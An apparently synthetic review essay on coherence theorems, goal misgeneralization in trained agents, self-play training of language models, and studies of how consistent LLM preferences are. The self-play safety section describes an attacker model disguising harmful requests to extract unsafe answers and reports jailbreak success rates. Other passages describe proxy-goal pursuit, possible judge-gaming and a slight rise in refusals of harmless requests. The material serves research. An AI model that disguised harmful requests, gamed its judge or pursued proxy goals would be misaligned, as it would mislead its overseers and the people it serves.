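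Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows all the offers in advance, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Wentworth's alternative, to trade only for something strictly better, also prevents the loss of the dollar. But if the final offer is the egg plus a dollar, an agent following this rule never accepts the album and so misses a free gain.

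Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume that the victim's preferences are complete. Thornley concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to satisfy any of the four conditions.

A commenter objected that hardly anyone had claimed otherwise, since a very powerful system could break the rules of expected utility in some trivial situation with no practical effect. Thornley replied that the post was disputing a weaker claim, namely that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. None of the usually cited theorems establishes even this weaker claim.

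Another objection is that the policy can work out badly for an agent that doesn't know what options will come later. In the discussion of *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reader imagines someone who turns down a first suitor, meets only less appealing ones afterwards, and has to refuse them all under the policy. The reader concedes that if this person can't rank being single against being married, they haven't chosen a dominated option. But the reader still suspects that in a rich enough world, a system with fairly simple preferences can avoid dominated strategies only by coming close to maximizing expected utility. The post's author doubts this, and neither offers a proof.

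*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, a 2026 post, gets a proof by requiring consistency across many more situations. It derives expected utility from premises about choices in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. One premise is that the agent's rule for choosing applies to every logically possible finite tree. A system that learns one game meets only the trees in that game, so its training can't test most of what this premise requires.

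### The costs and benefits of being unexploitable

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) questions whether capable systems would become immune to money pumps at all. No money pump exists for violations of the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem excessive. An AI system that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad could reasonably behave this way.

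Some successful organizations are vulnerable to money pumps. Bales describes a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have consistent preferences, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Many company boards vote this way despite strong competition, presumably because the cycles do little harm or voting has other advantages.

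A money pump requires someone who knows the victim's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Such a person usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the conditions of expected utility doesn't protect against these. For example, KataGo's attackers won because KataGo misjudged which stones were safe, and more consistent preferences would not have helped it.

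Consistency also has drawbacks. The effort it takes could instead improve other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes too much computation when possible states of the world are described in fine detail. And a system with a cycle of preferences might choose not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that ranks A above C would sometimes give up resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

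Bales therefore defends a more modest prediction, that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximizers. The push should be strongest in situations that the systems often face and where exploitation is a real danger. The chess player fits this pattern, learning to value draws consistently because draws are common and misjudging them loses points.

Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model how a system behaves. An observer who sees Thornley's agent keep the album could describe the agent as preferring the album, even if it never ranked the two options.

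Bales also accepts Shah's point that calling a system an expected-utility maximizer predicts nothing until someone limits which utility functions it might have. Abstract arguments might supply some limits, for instance by showing that capable systems tend to have simple utility functions. Another approach is to study what goals current training methods tend to produce.

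## Which goals adversarially trained systems learn

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments in which a trained system kept its skills in a new situation but pursued the wrong goal. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to score was to reach the coin, which was worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The character still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

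Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Running right, a proxy goal, earned the same points as going for the coin in every training level, so the score did not favour either goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere.

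The character might have been heading for the tall wall at the end, but further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the interpretation that it had learned to move right. They also found that two parts of the system had learned different proxies. The part that chooses moves had learned a direction, while the part that estimates future score had also learned to favour a location, so even this simple player did not have one goal that all its parts shared.

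### Letting an adversary choose the mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which, unlike in CoinRun, an adversary searches for levels that would expose the proxy. The adversary picks the levels where the learner's regret is highest, and the learner tries to minimize that regret.

Suppose a mouse earns one point for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. The goal of ordinary training is a high average score over this fixed mix. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.999, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct this behavior. An adversary can put the cheese somewhere else every time. The mouse then scores 0 when it could have scored 1 by going to the cheese, so its regret (the best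 possible score minus its own) is 1.

When the cheese is in the corner, the same moves achieve both goals, so a mouse that is good at reaching the corner has no regret. All its regret comes from mazes where the goals conflict. An adversary that looks for high regret will therefore find those mazes, even if nobody knows the proxy in advance.

An adversary trained only to lower the mouse's score could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from that maze. An adversary trained to maximize regret would not choose it, because no policy can score there and regret is therefore zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case score can leave a proxy goal in place when no policy can score well on some levels. A Go opponent also tries to lower the learner's score rather than raise its regret, so their results do not carry over directly to ordinary self-play.

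They prove two theorems, which can be stated for scores between 0 and 1:

1. *Ordinary training can fail.* Suppose the goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, and training gets within ε of the best possible average score. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard and still pursues the proxy perfectly after training. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, without showing how likely it is.
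2. *Minimax-regret training cannot fail in this way.* If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same set.

The second theorem holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy has no regret on any level. The trained policy's worst regret is therefore at most ε, and its average regret over any mix of levels cannot exceed its worst. If the policy can't observe the whole level, the bound also includes any regret that no policy could avoid.

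The theorem assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the goals conflict. The adversary makes the learner's behaviour match the reward more closely, but does not supply a goal of its own. If the designers had scored those levels wrongly, it would train the learner to follow that mistake.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three maze games. They varied the share of training levels in which the goals conflict from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mouse on levels of that kind. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour:

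| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against two adversaries. One adversary stores the levels where the learner's regret seems highest and replays them, and the other also makes small changes to the stored levels. Both require the best possible score in each level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated using the learner's best score there so far.

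In the corner game, both adversaries prevented misgeneralization when the goals conflicted in 1% of levels, with either way of measuring regret. The adversary that edits levels did best. With exact regret, it prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every share of conflicting levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

Weaker versions failed when conflicting levels were very rare, because an adversary cannot replay a level it has never come across. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a conflicting one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, the adversary could prevent misgeneralization even if training began with no conflicting levels.

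In the keys game, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Suppose the learner could open all three chests but has never opened more than one. Its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary moves on to other levels. KataGo had a similar problem in self-play, because its opponent had the same blind spots it did.

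These experiments measured scores, so they show that behaviour follows the intended goal more closely, but not that the network represents that goal. To show that, researchers would have to redirect the mouse by intervening on its network, as Bush and colleagues did with an agent in Sokoban. The behaviour was also a matter of degree, since in one test with 122 versions of the same maze, mice trained with the weaker methods reached the cheese in some positions but not in others.

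When two goals lead to the same behaviour in every maze, even perfect behaviour cannot show which one the system learned. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. An adversary that could only move walls and yellow lines could not have revealed whether the mouse was following colour or shape. The cheese games also have only one source of points, so they cannot show whether adversarial training makes a system weigh several goals consistently.

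### What language models learn from self-play

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and the only score for play comes from the result at the end of the game. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, which had nothing to do with the games. As a comparison, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model. The table gives average scores:

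| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large for models trained only to predict text, and small for the two that had already been trained further. Reasoning seems to improve more when the opponent also improves. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues think the learner had found weaknesses in the Gemini model that it could exploit repeatedly.

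Skill also carried over to other games. The model trained on three games won an average of 72% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash in three games it had not trained on, compared with 19% for the model it started from. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 66%, so much of this improvement may come from learning to follow instructions and reason step by step. Later work reports similar transfer. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average mathematics score rose from 24.1 to 36.6. *Stratagem* (2026) found that training on several games gave better results than training on a single game in six of nine benchmarks.

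One habit that spread from games to mathematics in SPIRAL was calculating expected value. For example, a poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling loses two. Liu, Yu and colleagues found such calculations in 78% of games late in training, but in only 28% of mathematics solutions. Working through a problem case by case transferred better, appearing in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Calculating expected chips is a technique for reaching a goal that the rules of poker supply, so its use doesn't show that the model's own choices fit one utility function.

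The pressure to win did not always favour reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues normally compare each result with the average for the same game and side, since moving first can be an advantage. Without this correction, the model began to produce bare moves, as its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

### Self-play for safety

Adversarial self-play can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model takes turns as attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender earns points by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a separate model judges the result.

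Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, at which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. "Safe" here means only that the judge scores the response as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less than zero. The defender could refuse everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If any prompt produced a lower score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and bring the average below zero, so no prompt can get an unsafe answer. This is the logic of a maximin strategy, which makes the worst-case score as high as possible.

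Actual training stopped well short of this equilibrium. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a comparison version that trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks:

| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuard attacks that succeed | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
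| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better against two of the three kinds of attack, though it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. It may have done better because its attacks were more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Attackers that adapt still succeeded against the model. One that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

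A model trained this way might have learned to satisfy the judge rather than to avoid harm. Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked this by training with one judge and scoring with another, which is similar to moving the coin in CoinRun. The improvement remained, so the model had not simply learned one judge's quirks. But these tests all measure whether the model refuses or answers a request, not whether it would avoid causing harm while carrying out a long task of its own.

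In both studies, a single network learns to pursue opposite results. It learns both to refuse harmful requests and to extract harmful answers, and the prompt determines which it does. An observer could still fit a single utility function to this behavior, such as "win for whichever side you are given". But whoever writes the prompt would still set the goal, much as the agent in the theorem about many goals receives each goal from outside.

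### Measured consistency of preferences

The strongest evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models were also more decisive than smaller ones, and a single utility function predicted their choices better.

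*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found similarly consistent preferences in financial choices. Twelve models ranked investments that differed in average return and risk almost perfectly consistently, and all were risk-averse. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the other two.

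Other studies find much less consistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking plus random error could not explain such choices, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

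Chawla and colleagues use a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time to pass. Picking A over C only 55% of the time would fail the test but would not create a cycle. They also assume that every option has the same kind of random error, while Mazeika and colleagues let it differ between options. Both findings can therefore be correct. The mixture of rankings also appeared in some models' answers to factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, so it cannot be purely a conflict of values.

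Averaging a model's answers can make its choices look more consistent than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse, using 12 sets of examples for each model. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to follow it more than half the time, but only 8 did when it had to follow it at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet averaging each model's answers produced neat and nearly identical rankings for four of the five models.

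Averaging over the order of the options can hide a cycle in a model's preferences. Suppose that in one order a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. In the other order it picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C 90% of the time. On average it picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time and A over C 65% of the time, so the cycle disappears. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, so their low rate of cycles describes a model's average choices better than its choice on any one occasion. Wasson and colleagues recorded answers before the models had done any reasoning, and reasoning might have made the answers more consistent.

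Developers can train consistency directly, without an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small models worked examples of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. If unnecessary support for a student costs $100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs $1,000, a model should offer support whenever it estimates the chance of dropping out at above 9.1%. The training made the models much more likely to act on the probabilities they stated, including in subjects they had not trained on. The prompt supplied the costs, so the models learned to apply a utility function they were given.

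No published study appears to isolate how adversarial training affects the consistency of a model's preferences. Research on reinforcement learning in language models has concentrated on mathematics and programming, according to *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). *Coopshift* (2026) uses a method close to what such a study would need. It measures how well a model cooperates after each stage of its training, but no stage involves playing against an opponent. Researchers could test for an effect by asking Mazeika's questions of the models that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained by self-play, by imitation and against fixed opponents. There is little reason to expect self-play to make preferences about pet parrots more consistent, though, because those preferences don't affect the result of a poker game.

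### Goals and observers

In all these experiments, a researcher proposes a goal and checks how well it fits. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively. One measure they criticize rates how directed a system is at a goal by how well its decisions match those predicted by assuming it optimizes for that goal. The result depends on how finely the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything yellow. In another of their examples, a black hole swallows the mouse wherever it goes, so wandering at random looks like perfect pursuit of the black hole.

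Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal, because systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against interpretability research in general, since networks with very different weights can do the same calculation. The Sokoban studies used activations rather than weights.

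Their argument is especially relevant to adversarial training. The measure they criticize assumes that other agents' decisions don't affect how well the system does. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and a mouse that turns away may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to account for this grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A system that has learned to mislead its opponents would be particularly hard to assess from its moves.

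Still, some descriptions predict behaviour better than others. "Collect the coin" and "move right" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until the coin was moved, after which only "move right" did. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. On this view, the minimax-regret experiments show that "reach the cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour better after adversarial training than after ordinary training, in the mazes tested. Whether a description fits can also depend on the researcher's method. Gemini's moral choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings when they are averaged, but none of the 12 separate sets of choices does.

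Poor performance adds to the ambiguity, because a system may fail to reach a goal through lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate grids, some of which had a key but no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. This could mean that the model has a weak preference for keys or that it wrongly expects to need one. Telling the model that no door exists and making it choose between picking up the key and reaching the goal would help to distinguish these explanations.
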